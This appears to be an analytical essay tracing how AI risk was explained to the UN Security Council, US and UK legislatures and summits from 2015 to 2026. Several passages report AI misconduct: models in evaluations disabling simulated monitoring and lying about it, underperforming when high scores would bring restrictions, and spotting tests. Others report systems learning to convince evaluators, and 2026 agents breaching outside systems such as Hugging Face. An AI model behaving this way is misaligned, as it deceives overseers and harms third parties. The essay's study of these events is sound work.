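# AI Risk in Political Forums, from the UN Security Council to National Legislatures, and How Its Explanation Changed

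## How AI risk became a matter for governments

For decades, a small number of computer scientists and philosophers studied the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023, heads of AI companies, scientists and ministers have argued about these risks before the United Nations Security Council, the US Congress, the UK Parliament and a series of international summits. Their listeners are mostly diplomats and legislators without technical training, who often hear the arguments in speeches of a few minutes.

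Misuse and loss of control are two dangers that come up repeatedly. Misuse means people using an AI system to cause harm, for example by making a biological weapon. Loss of control means people can no longer correct, restrain or stop AI systems. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, named both when he addressed the Security Council in September 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Governments had already included both in the declaration they issued in 2023 at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England.

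### Misuse, loss of control and the terms around them

Misuse is the easier of the two to explain because it involves a person who wants to design a pathogen, break into a network or run a fraud, and who uses an AI system to supply knowledge or labour they lack. The evidence for it is also more developed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that the Bletchley governments asked for, found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were already using AI in their operations. Its findings on biological weapons are less certain. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons, but it remains hard to assess how much practical obstacles still hold novices back. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise places criminal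 misuse among the risks already seen more clearly in actual incidents.

Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". They say it would require AI systems to have certain abilities, such as evading monitoring and carrying out long plans, and a tendency to use those abilities against human control. People would also have to deploy the systems where they could do damage, for example with access to an energy grid or to large amounts of computing power. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome. Others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Based on research published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of that time were not capable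 enough to cause loss of control.

Why software would have such a tendency is a question for alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers do not write a modern AI model's behaviour line by line. They train it on examples and feedback, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers after each error, and nobody can tell in advance what rule the model has learned. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent (a system that acts on its own towards a goal) to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was right, without making the answers any better. Neither case is frightening in itself, but the worry is that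 a system with far greater abilities and real permissions could make the same kind of error.

Officials also hear a great deal about evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. To measure misuse, researchers can compare how well people perform a task with an AI system and with an ordinary internet connection. To study loss of control, they place a model in a staged situation. Some models, instructed to reach a goal at all costs, disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about what they had done. Evaluations are less reliable when models can distinguish a test from real use, which they increasingly do. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual when told in the prompt that a high score would lead to restrictions. A minister who learns that a model passed its safety tests would therefore want to know whether it could tell that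 it was being tested.

The remaining two terms describe what AI might become. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, though speakers use the word loosely. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told US senators that it means AI that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. A week earlier, President Trump had used it in his UN address simply as a name for AI, as Anews reported in *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026). The glossary that Bengio and colleagues wrote for policymakers has no entry for superintelligence, but it does define artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

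Recursive self-improvement, also missing from that glossary, means AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human involvement. The fear is that development would move too fast for people to supervise. Kokotajlo told the senators that people at AI companies now resemble managers of AI employees, and that they would come to resemble the board of a company that employs only AIs, dependent on AI-written explanations of what is going on. He said his personal guess was about a 50% chance that companies will have automated the whole research process by the end of 2028.

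### Before 2023

Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, three founders of computing and its theory, raised the possibility of losing control of machines. Public bodies took up the subject much later, and at first mentioned it only in passing.

On 7 October 2015 Georgia's mission to the UN and the UN's crime and justice research institute held a side event in New York, which the institute lists as *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015) reports that Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, briefed representatives from around the world on the security risks of AI and other future technologies. The physicist Max Tegmark also spoke, and Gizmodo reported that the discussion turned to superintelligence. The setting framed AI as one more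 item on the agenda of people who worked on dangerous materials. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects what the problem is, who causes it and what should be done.

Congress began with a broad overview of AI that included policy and the effects on commerce. A Senate commerce subcommittee held the hearing, "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 November 2016. *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Ted Cruz, described it as the first congressional hearing solely on AI. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, which was then a year old, was one of the five witnesses. The *Statement of Greg Brockman* called the hearing a first chance for senators to analyse AI's potential impacts. Horvitz (2016), who headed a research laboratory at Microsoft, testified in that role and mentioned separately in *Reflections on the Status and Future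 of Artificial Intelligence* that he co-chaired the new Partnership on AI.

Researchers did not have a finished account of the danger when politicians began to ask about it. Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The worry was not rare, however. Critch and Krueger cite a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, and 48% wanted society to give more priority to reducing AI's risks.

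They had three reasons for the silence. Computer scientists did not usually write about the possible harms of their own work. Science-fiction coverage in the press put some academics off. And researchers whose work was relevant to extinction tended to explain it through smaller, present-day safety problems, which were more concrete. Because researchers were already choosing their words with readers in mind, the technical literature before 2023 is hard to use as a baseline for judging how politics changed the message.

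Critch and Krueger also focused on extinction rather than wider catastrophes, partly because extinction is concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters. Public advocacy adopted this emphasis. They also argued that AI could threaten humanity's survival without reaching human level, let alone superintelligence. This argument appears to have had less influence, judging by how freely politicians now use the word "superintelligence".

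### ChatGPT and the one-sentence statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Officials who wanted to understand general-purpose AI had until then relied on specialists' descriptions, but now they could type in a question themselves. The systems of that time could not reliably pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine. Three years later, according to Bengio and colleagues, the leading systems did, and almost a billion people used such systems in daily life.

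In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not sign it and complained that it lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023). He did sign the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May. Its single sentence reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

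*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 people who worked in AI had signed the statement by the first day. They included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies were building the technology, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Professors at Chinese universities also signed, as did Ted Lieu, a sitting member of the US House of Representatives; Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs; and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. The organisers noted in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not signed.

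The organisers gave two purposes. A short text would make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks, which they had found hard to do. It would also create common knowledge by letting everyone who worried see how many others did. Brevity helped with both, but the sentence left out whether extinction would come through misuse or loss of control, and what governments ought to do. Fortune observed that the new text was hardly more nuanced than the letter Altman had criticised, but that it dropped the contentious call for a pause.

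The one-sentence statement compared AI risk to pandemics and nuclear war, for which governments already have agencies, budgets and, in the nuclear case, treaties, but it did not explain how AI could cause extinction. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety extended the nuclear comparison with a quotation from Robert Oppenheimer and a call by its director, Dan Hendrycks, for the sort of conversation that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb. Hendrycks also spoke of immediate harms such as malicious use and misinformation, which the statement did not mention.

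On 7 June the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety. On 18 July the Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI, and the scheduled speakers included Yi Zeng, a Chinese professor who had signed the statement. This timing does not establish that the statement prompted either event, because official interest had begun before anyone signed it. The UK had published a white paper on regulating AI in March, as Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) noted in its preview of the July meeting.

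### The forums and what they can produce

The Security Council has fifteen members, who take turns holding its presidency for a month. The president has wide freedom to choose a subject for a special meeting, usually circulates a concept note with questions for the other members, and invites briefers, outside speakers who address the Council before its members do. At a briefing, the members then respond, and at an open debate other UN states may also speak. Either kind of meeting can lead to a resolution, which needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member, or a presidential statement, which needs all fifteen members to agree, but many thematic meetings produce only speeches. These are recorded word for word in an official UN document whose number begins S/PV. Members also hold informal "Arria-formula" meetings, which leave no such record. China, Kenya and Mexico organised one on emerging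 technologies in May 2021. Before the 2023 meeting, Security Council Report expected members to differ even on whether the Council was the right place to discuss AI.

A legislative hearing gives listeners more power over the speaker. In Congress, a committee's majority picks the subject and most of the witnesses. Each witness submits written testimony, speaks for about five minutes and then takes questions from members. Many legislatures can also subpoena witnesses and put them under oath, though not everyone complies. When the New York City Council held a hearing on AI in October 2026, senior staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath, while SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026). A hearing makes no law, but it leaves a transcript and is sometimes followed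 by a bill or a committee report. Committees can also write reports on their own initiative. The House intelligence committee warned of a disaster akin to the attacks of 11 September 2001 if the country failed to imagine what AI could do, according to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026).

Select committees in the UK Parliament work more slowly. A cross-party group of members chooses a topic, invites anyone to submit written evidence, questions some of those people in public and publishes a report with recommendations. The government normally replies within about two months and can reject the recommendations. The written evidence is unusually useful for studying how people explain AI risk, because it includes submissions from people who would never get one of the few seats at a hearing.

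In closed briefings, company staff, intelligence officers or scientists can discuss classified or commercially sensitive findings with officials. The public learns what was said only if a participant summarizes it, so public records will not show whether speakers are blunter or more technical in private.

A summit's main product is usually a declaration that diplomats negotiate before the leaders arrive. These declarations are not binding, but they can lead to further work. The Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 led to the International AI Safety Report, and meetings in Seoul, Paris and India followed. The UN also gained its own expert bodies, a 39-member advisory group in 2023 and a scientific panel that the General Assembly created in 2025, according to *AI leaders to brief UN*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Only a small group of people explain AI risk to governments, and some of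 them appear in nearly every kind of forum. Bengio, for example, chairs the International AI Safety Report and, according to Arab News, co-chairs the UN panel. He also signed the 2023 statement and briefed the Council in 2026.

### The summer of 2026 and three possible causes of change

In the summer of 2026, AI companies' agents accessed outside computer systems without authorization. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The companies' disclosures drew heavy political attention to AI firms that autumn.

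The incident was not loss of control by Bengio and colleagues' strict definition, because people regained control. But people explaining the risk to officials in September 2026 could name an incident and a victim, whereas in 2023 they had to ask officials to imagine a future system. This makes it harder to tell whether speaking to officials and a wider public has changed how people explain the technical risk.

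A researcher in 2020 might write about systems that pursue a wrongly specified objective, while a witness in 2026 might tell legislators that companies are losing control of their machines. The two accounts may differ because of the audience, since legislators need plainer words and respond to different concerns than reviewers do. They may differ because of the speaker, since a company's chief executive has different interests from an academic, and even one organisation's position can change greatly between a co-founder's testimony in 2016 and its head's testimony ten years later. Or the witness may be describing new technology or events that the researcher could not have seen. These causes are also connected, because whoever runs a forum chooses who speaks in it, and an incident changes what both speaker and audience know.

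Some kinds of evidence separate the effects of speaker, events and audience better than others. Official records establish who said what and when, but all three can change between one meeting and the next. Comparing what one person wrote for specialists with what they told officials within the same few months gives the best view of the audience's influence, because the speaker and the events are nearly constant. Kokotajlo's full written testimony and his five-minute talk allow a narrower comparison, in which the senators are the same and only the format differs. Studies of large collections of political texts can show whether a shift in vocabulary came before or after a particular event, though they often group many speakers together. Surveys measure what the public and officials believe, which is relevant to what a speaker might expect them to accept. Experiments can isolate the effect of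 wording by randomly assigning different versions to listeners. They can show that a phrase works on an audience, but not whether anyone chose it for that reason.

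## The Security Council meetings of 2023, 2024 and 2025

The Security Council held high-level meetings on AI in July 2023, December 2024 and September 2025. The UN has published verbatim records of the first two and an automatic transcript of the third, so anyone can compare what ministers and experts said at each.

Such records are good evidence of a government's public position, but poor evidence of what a minister privately believes or whether a briefer changed anyone's mind. In 2023 the Swiss representative quoted a line from one of that morning's briefers, so some delegates were listening. But much of what delegates say is written in advance, sometimes by someone else. At the same meeting, Mozambique's deputy foreign minister told members that only humans had written his speech, and Brazil's ambassador later said that ChatGPT had written the opening paragraph of his.

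The 2025 transcript needs more care because speech-recognition software produced it and the UN does not treat it as an official record. It contains errors, such as "Joshua Vencio" for Yoshua Bengio. It is reliable enough for the positions speakers took, but less so for their exact words.

### July 2023

The United Kingdom held the presidency and put AI on the agenda under the title "opportunities and risks for international peace and security", with its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, as chair. The UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) records that Britain justified the subject by saying AI would affect the Council's own work. Britain said AI could upset deterrence between states, was already spreading disinformation faster, and might help governments or armed groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. Britain also wanted to promote the summit it would hold at Bletchley Park that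 autumn.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke first. More than half of his speech dealt with how to govern AI. On its dangers, he spoke mainly of terrorists, criminals and states that might use AI to attack infrastructure or flood a country with false information. He also found the combination of AI with nuclear weapons or biotechnology deeply alarming. He spent a couple of sentences on existential risk. He said that AI's creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", as some of them had done in the one-sentence statement seven weeks earlier, but he did not endorse the warning himself. He added that the UN would be failing present and future generations if it did nothing.

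Guterres welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN body on AI and named three existing organisations as models. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and can report a country to the Security Council. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets technical standards for air travel. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses published research and has no enforcement powers. Guterres seemed to want elements of all three, since his new body would gather expertise and also administer agreed "mechanisms of monitoring and governance". He admitted that the nuclear comparison had limits because powerful models were already available to the public, software could cross borders almost without trace, and private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies.

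Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke next and argued mainly that governments could not leave AI to a few competing companies, including his own. He traced the danger to misuse and unpredictability, which he explained by comparison with engines and hired labour, and he asked governments to invest in testing. At the time there were no standards, or even best practices, for testing the most advanced systems for misuse or safety. Without them, he said, companies would always know more than the governments overseeing them, which could lead to regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to oversee. Clark did not mention extinction or describe a future in which people could no longer stop an AI system.

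Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the Council that both near-term and long-term AI "carry a risk of causing human extinction". His near-term argument was unusual because it started from the limits of existing systems, which he had just called information-processing tools with no real understanding. He worried that such a system might exploit human weaknesses without knowing what a human, or death, is. His long-term concern was that nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding one might take decades. He did not estimate how likely any of this was or describe how exploiting human weaknesses would lead to everyone's death. He proposed that the Council set up a working group of experts on AI.

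Mozambique, China and Ecuador discussed the idea that people might lose control of AI. Mozambique's deputy minister went furthest. He said there was concern that AI was advancing so fast that it "may no longer be safely controllable", and compared this to the tale of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. He also claimed that AI models were already programming themselves in a loop of self-improvement, which overstated what the systems of 2023 could do. Yet he proposed only that states negotiate a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk. Zhang Jun, China's ambassador, wanted to prevent AI from "running away from us like a wild horse" and to make sure that people could "press the pause button at critical moments". Ecuador's ambassador used the researchers' term, alignment, which he explained as how to ensure that AI's discoveries "will serve us rather than destroy us". He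 used the phrase "existential challenge", however, to refer to robots in warfare.

Albania's ambassador mentioned warnings about the fate of civilisation too, but attributed them to people who were "more alarmist". He was more worried about deliberate misuse. So were most of the other members:

- France said that, above all, generative AI could intensify information warfare, and pointed to disinformation in Mali, in the Central African Republic and around Russia's war against Ukraine.
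- The United States spoke of disinformation, bias, cyberattacks and repression, and said that no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people".
- Malta called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.
- Ghana feared that such weapons would set off the kind of competition that nuclear weapons had.
- Gabon concentrated on terrorists and criminals, and Switzerland on disinformation and on stereotypes in the data from which AI systems learn.
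- The United Arab Emirates warned against discrimination, but also against rules so rigid that they would hold back emerging economies.
- Japan wanted AI to stay under the rule of law and said that it should not become "a tool for rulers".

Three members questioned how far the subject belonged in the Council. Dmitry Polyanskiy, speaking for Russia, said the choice of venue was "not obvious to us" because the British had not shown any real connection between AI and peace and security. He said he had put the question to an AI system, which had listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation as threats. He then told the Council that the connection was "somewhat artificial" and that the AI agreed with him, although its answer contradicted this. He also argued that scientists needed years to establish what the risks were and that specialised UN groups were already discussing military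 AI and cybersecurity, and he said Russia opposed any supranational body to oversee the technology. Finally, he asked who would benefit from AI when 89% of Europeans had internet access and only 25% of people in low-income countries did.

Brazil's ambassador argued that AI was mostly a civilian technology, so it was premature to treat it mainly as a security issue. He asked members "not to overly securitize the topic" by concentrating discussion in the Council, and said the General Assembly, where every state has a seat, was the better place for a long-term discussion. Ghana also wanted the wider membership to draw up the principles. Both countries still wanted the Council to pay attention to AI, and Brazil expected it to stay ready to respond to incidents.

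### December 2024

Seventeen months later the United States made AI the subject of one of the main events of its own presidency. According to Security Council Report, the United States used its concept note to propose building on the Council's earlier discussions of emerging technologies. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the meeting, and the briefers were Guterres and two computer scientists: Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University.

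In the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), LeCun told members that there was no evidence that "current forms of AI present any existential risk", or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He said current systems did not understand the physical world, had no lasting memory and could not really reason or plan. He was describing the systems of December 2024, which long predated agents of the kind that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

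LeCun did expect AI to surpass human intellectual abilities eventually, probably over a decade or two. He said that these superintelligent systems would "do our bidding and remain under our control", because guardrails would shape their behaviour much as inviolable laws would shape ours. He did not explain how developers would make the guardrails inviolable, which is the problem alignment researchers are trying to solve. He advised letting free, open-source models spread and unifying regulation so that it did not hinder them. This was also Meta's strategy, and he told the Council that people had downloaded the company's open models 650 million times.

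Li spoke mainly about who gets to build AI. She said a few large corporations and countries had most of the computing power and data. She wanted governments to invest on the scale of a moonshot and to found an international research institute. The risks she named were algorithmic bias, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems, and she said researchers still had much to learn about how serious they were.

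Guterres emphasized war far more than he had in 2023. He said that recent conflicts had become testing grounds for military AI, and that AI was eroding human control over the use of force. He also raised deepfakes, the energy and water that data centres consume, and the rush for critical minerals. He no longer mentioned the warnings of existential risk from AI's creators.

Among the members, only the Republic of Korea clearly described a loss of control. Its ambassador said that future dangers could come from people who abuse AI and also "from AI being out of human control", but gave little idea of how that might happen. Slovenia's representative repeated Guterres's description of AI as an existential threat, but then cited the reported use of AI to pick targets in Gaza as proof that the risks were "not speculative or distant". Russia's ambassador thought all members could agree that AI must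 not dominate human beings, and China's wanted AI to be "under control", without saying what would happen if it were not.

In 2023, Mozambique and Ecuador were among the members most willing to talk about AI escaping its makers' control. Both were still on the Council in 2024, but neither raised an existential risk from AI that year. Mozambique's minister spoke of disinformation, cybercrime, terrorism and fair access to technology, and Ecuador's of geopolitical rivalry, criminal groups and autonomous weapons. When Mozambique's minister spoke of aligning AI systems, she meant aligning them with the UN Charter and human rights. Even the British ambassador, whose government had hosted the Bletchley summit, spent most of his time on the benefits of AI for peacekeeping and development.

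Different officials spoke for these countries in 2023 and 2024, and different experts had briefed them, so the change in their statements does not necessarily mean that diplomats had lost interest in the larger danger. Just before they spoke in 2023, a scientist had warned the Council of extinction, while in 2024 another had dismissed the idea. The presidency invites the briefers, so a change of presidency can change what the other speakers respond to.

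Other members talked about unequal power. Algeria's ambassador said the gap in AI between rich and poor countries was a matter of sovereignty and security. Guyana backed a global fund to help developing countries, and was alarmed by weapons programmed to choose targets without further human approval. Sierra Leone warned that disinformation could destabilise African countries whose digital infrastructure was still developing. China attacked the "small cliques" that, in its view, wrote rules for everyone else.

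Blinken took the most ambitious position on the Council's role, saying that members should use their collective power "to help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". He did not say what the norms would be or how the Council would enforce them. The progress he cited consisted mostly of voluntary measures: commitments by American companies, a code of conduct from the G7, a new network of government institutes that test AI, and two General Assembly resolutions.

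Vasily Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador, said the Council was the wrong platform for AI because the issue was global and world leaders had already given the work to other parts of the UN at a summit that September. He accused the United States of writing rules for others while exempting itself, and noted that eight days earlier it had blacklisted four Russian technology companies, including one that had been a finalist in an American facial-recognition contest.

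### September 2025

The Republic of Korea, an elected member, held the third meeting on 24 September, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. President Lee Jae-myung chaired the open debate, and presidents and prime ministers from outside the Council took part. The United Nations described the purpose as building a shared understanding of AI and considering what role the Council might play in using AI's opportunities and reducing its risks. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) gives the speeches from the first day, after which Lee suspended the debate until the following afternoon.

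Guterres listed four priorities: human control over the use of force, coherent international regulation, protection against false information in conflicts, and help for countries that lacked the skills and computing power to take part. He again asked for a treaty by 2026 banning autonomous weapons that operate without human control.

Bengio returned the discussion to the possibility of catastrophe. He said that, if trends continued, AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in perhaps five or ten years, and that scientists still did not know how to design systems that would reliably follow instructions and not harm anyone. He then described three risks, in an order that may have suited his audience: the concentration of economic, political or military power; malicious use, such as help with biological weapons; and misalignment, which in the extreme case could leave AI operating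 "irreversibly outside of anyone's control". That would put all of humanity at risk, and he asked governments to plan for it even if the probability was small.

Countries that distrust each other would need technical means of checking that others were keeping an AI agreement, as they have for nuclear weapons. Bengio said that researchers were working on such methods for both software and hardware. He also mentioned that more than 200 public figures, including former heads of state, had called that week for international "red lines" against unacceptable uses and behaviour of AI.

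The other expert briefer, Yejin Choi of Stanford, said little about catastrophe. She argued that the industry had relied too heavily on ever larger models, which only a handful of companies could afford. She wanted governments to fund smaller systems that learn from less data, shared computing resources, and models that work properly in languages other than English.

Several members now used very strong language, though often not about Bengio's scenario. Lee recalled Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub that might grow up to devour us. He said that if AI escaped human control, the result would be a dystopia of disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks, all of which are things people do with AI. David Lammy, the British deputy prime minister, said that superintelligence was on the horizon, but he described it as acting "on our behalf", and the dangers he listed were novel weapons,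 disinformation and unintended escalation. Russia's representative said that a race to develop a technology nobody fully understood could, like the arms race, pose "an existential risk to humanity's future". Slovenia's president said that AI was neither artificial nor intelligent, but also agreed with Guterres that it was an existential threat.

Other speakers focused on weapons and inequality. Pakistan's defence minister said that in the recent fighting with India, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous loitering munitions against another for the first time. These are drones that circle until they find a target. He argued that AI makes force easier to use and leaves leaders less time to stop an escalation. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa had 18% of the world's people but 1% of its capacity to store and process data, and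 that the continent refused to be a laboratory for other countries' military technology. Sierra Leone's foreign minister began by recalling that earlier inventions had brought slave ships and gunpowder to Africa. Panama wanted independent audits of AI systems, and Denmark wanted clear responsibility for AI-enabled weapons. France opposed letting weapons make life-and-death decisions without human control. China also asked for AI to remain under human control, mainly in connection with autonomous weapons.

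Russia still doubted that AI in general fell within the Council's mandate. It added that Western states had too many of the fifteen seats and might use them to protect their technological lead. But it supported a coordinating role for the UN as a whole and welcomed the new bodies the General Assembly had created.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, objected more broadly, saying that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. He listed "so-called existential risk" with social equity and "climate catastrophism" as ideological fixations that stood in the way of progress. Bengio had spoken about the risk to humanity not long before. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*, a short summary by a civil-society project, described the main division of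 the day as between members who wanted common rules and those who preferred to leave governance to national frameworks.

### What changed between the meetings

Military AI became more prominent over the three years. In 2023 Guterres began with the spread of generative AI and discussed its misuse before turning to autonomous weapons. By 2025 human control over the use of force was his first priority, and speakers could illustrate the issue with examples from Gaza, Ukraine, Sudan and the border between India and Pakistan. They had no comparable example yet for loss of control in Bengio's sense.

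This shift also makes the word "control" ambiguous. Diplomats who demand "human control" usually mean that a person should approve an attack, whereas Bengio uses losing control to mean that nobody would be able to correct or switch off the system at all. The two ideas overlap, but a government can strongly support human approval of attacks and still regard loss of control as science fiction. The word "control" appears throughout the three texts, so anyone who relied on a word search would greatly overestimate how many governments had endorsed the warning about runaway AI.

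Proposals for new institutions became less ambitious. Of the three organisations Guterres had named in 2023, only the climate panel had a rough counterpart for AI two years later. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on AI and an annual "global dialogue" on how to govern it. No institution could yet inspect a company's systems, as the atomic energy agency inspects reactors, or set standards like those for aircraft. Guterres still mentioned nuclear arms control and aviation safety in 2025, but as proof that countries had managed dangerous technologies before. Members from every region, including Russia and China, welcomed the panel and the dialogue, perhaps because neither had authority over governments.

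A few speakers wanted more. Cambodia asked for a dedicated body under the Secretary-General, and China had proposed a new organisation for cooperation on AI. Morocco suggested that the Council consider a measure like its resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges every state to pass laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Morocco's suggestion, which concerned misuse by terrorists, was the closest anyone came on the first day to asking the Council for binding action on AI beyond the battlefield.

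The American position changed the most. In 2023 the US representative welcomed further discussion of when and how the Council should act against misuse. In 2024 Blinken spoke of enforcing norms, and nine months later Kratsios rejected central governance outright. The obvious explanation is the change of president in January 2025, which is enough to account for the reversal without appealing to the audience or the technology. The reversal was smaller than it sounds, since Blinken had never proposed a central authority and both men praised American companies and voluntary cooperation. But in 2023 Russia had been the member that opposed supranational oversight, and by 2025 the United States, which also has a veto, opposed it too.

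### Securitization, and the example of climate change

The Brazilian ambassador's plea not to "overly securitize" AI borrowed a word from the study of international relations. Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a nation or humanity, so that an audience accepts exceptional measures against it. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its best-known form in 1998. In their account, the attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim. Leaders can then take steps that ordinary politics would not allow, such as assuming emergency powers or using force.

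The theory is about persuasion, not whether the threat is real. A government can securitize a danger that hardly exists, and warnings about a grave one may fail to persuade. This makes the theory useful for studying the Council meetings, because we can assess how far the warnings persuaded their audience without first settling how dangerous AI is.

Yi Zeng warned the Council about existential risk from AI in 2023, and Bengio did so in 2025 with more explanation and more hedging. Members accepted the warning to varying degrees. Mozambique was willing to negotiate a treaty if evidence of the risk appeared, Korea twice took the possibility seriously, and the United States eventually called existential risk a fixation. No exceptional measures followed, and the 2023 and 2024 meetings ended without a vote. On the first day in 2025, most members who saw a role for the Council wanted it to hold regular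 briefings, encourage good practice or help to develop norms.

Autonomous weapons came closer, since many speakers agreed that they were dangerous and many wanted a ban or binding limits. But they expected to achieve this through ordinary treaty negotiations, which are normal politics by the theory's standards. The negotiations would take place largely in a group of government experts in Geneva that, as Russia pointed out, had not even agreed on terminology.

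Climate change shows how long an issue can remain in this position. The Council first debated it in April 2007, also at the United Kingdom's initiative. Over the following years, leaders of low-lying island states told the Council that rising seas threatened their countries' existence, and many members came to accept that climate change had consequences for security. In December 2021, Ireland and Niger put forward a draft resolution that would have made climate risks a regular part of the UN's work on preventing conflict. Twelve of the fifteen members voted for it. Russia vetoed it, India also voted against it, and China abstained.

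The climate draft asked for nothing very exceptional, and its twelve votes would have been enough in most settings. In the Council, however, it also had to avoid a veto. Opponents of action on AI have themselves compared the issue to climate. Nebenzia told the 2024 meeting that Americans had helped to create "a sort of religion of climate alarmism" before abandoning climate cooperation when it no longer suited them, and he expected them to do the same with their rules for AI. Kratsios, from the opposite side, dismissed fears about both climate and AI in one sentence. If AI follows the same course as climate, more alarming briefings will lead to more meetings long before they lead to a resolution.

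Governments may also want an issue in the Council for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous it is. In a 2022 study of UN speeches on climate change, Sabrina Arias found that permanent members gain from moving an issue to the Council, where they have a veto, from the General Assembly, where they have one vote each like every other member. The finding depends on deciding which speeches treat climate as a security threat. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had people and AI models label texts from fourteen political-science studies, and included Arias's as an especially hard case because even specialists struggle to define the concept.

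The AI meetings partly fit her argument. Two permanent members, the United Kingdom and the United States, organised the first two. China called the Council's role in governing AI "indispensable" in 2025 and had raised emerging technologies there informally in 2021. Brazil and Ghana, both temporary members, were among those who preferred the General Assembly. But Korea, also a temporary member, organised the third meeting, and Russia has argued against the Council's involvement every time, despite having a veto. Its complaint about Western overrepresentation may explain why. Russia can veto a resolution but has little say over how another country uses its month as Council president, including which experts the members hear first.

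## The Security Council meeting of September 2026 and the diplomacy around it

The Security Council took up AI again on 23 September 2026 and heard from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic for the first time. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in the chamber, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face joined by video. Yoshua Bengio returned as the fourth briefer, and Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, presided. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, cited Security Council Report's view that this was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

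News agencies provide most of the public account of what the speakers said. They agree closely on the proposals, but they quoted the most striking lines and emphasized them differently. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be...*, wrote for the Associated Press that the executives had "pleaded" with the UN to save the world. dpa-AFX opened with a more balanced phrase, "huge benefits and huge risks". The agencies also quoted the five permanent members much more than the ten elected ones, who had contributed much of the variety in the earlier meetings.

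### The scientific panel and the summer's talks

In June the leaders of the G7, which France chaired that year, met heads of AI companies over lunch. The lunch left out China, one of the two leading powers in AI, and Russia, because neither belongs to the G7. In July the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting in Geneva open to every member state.

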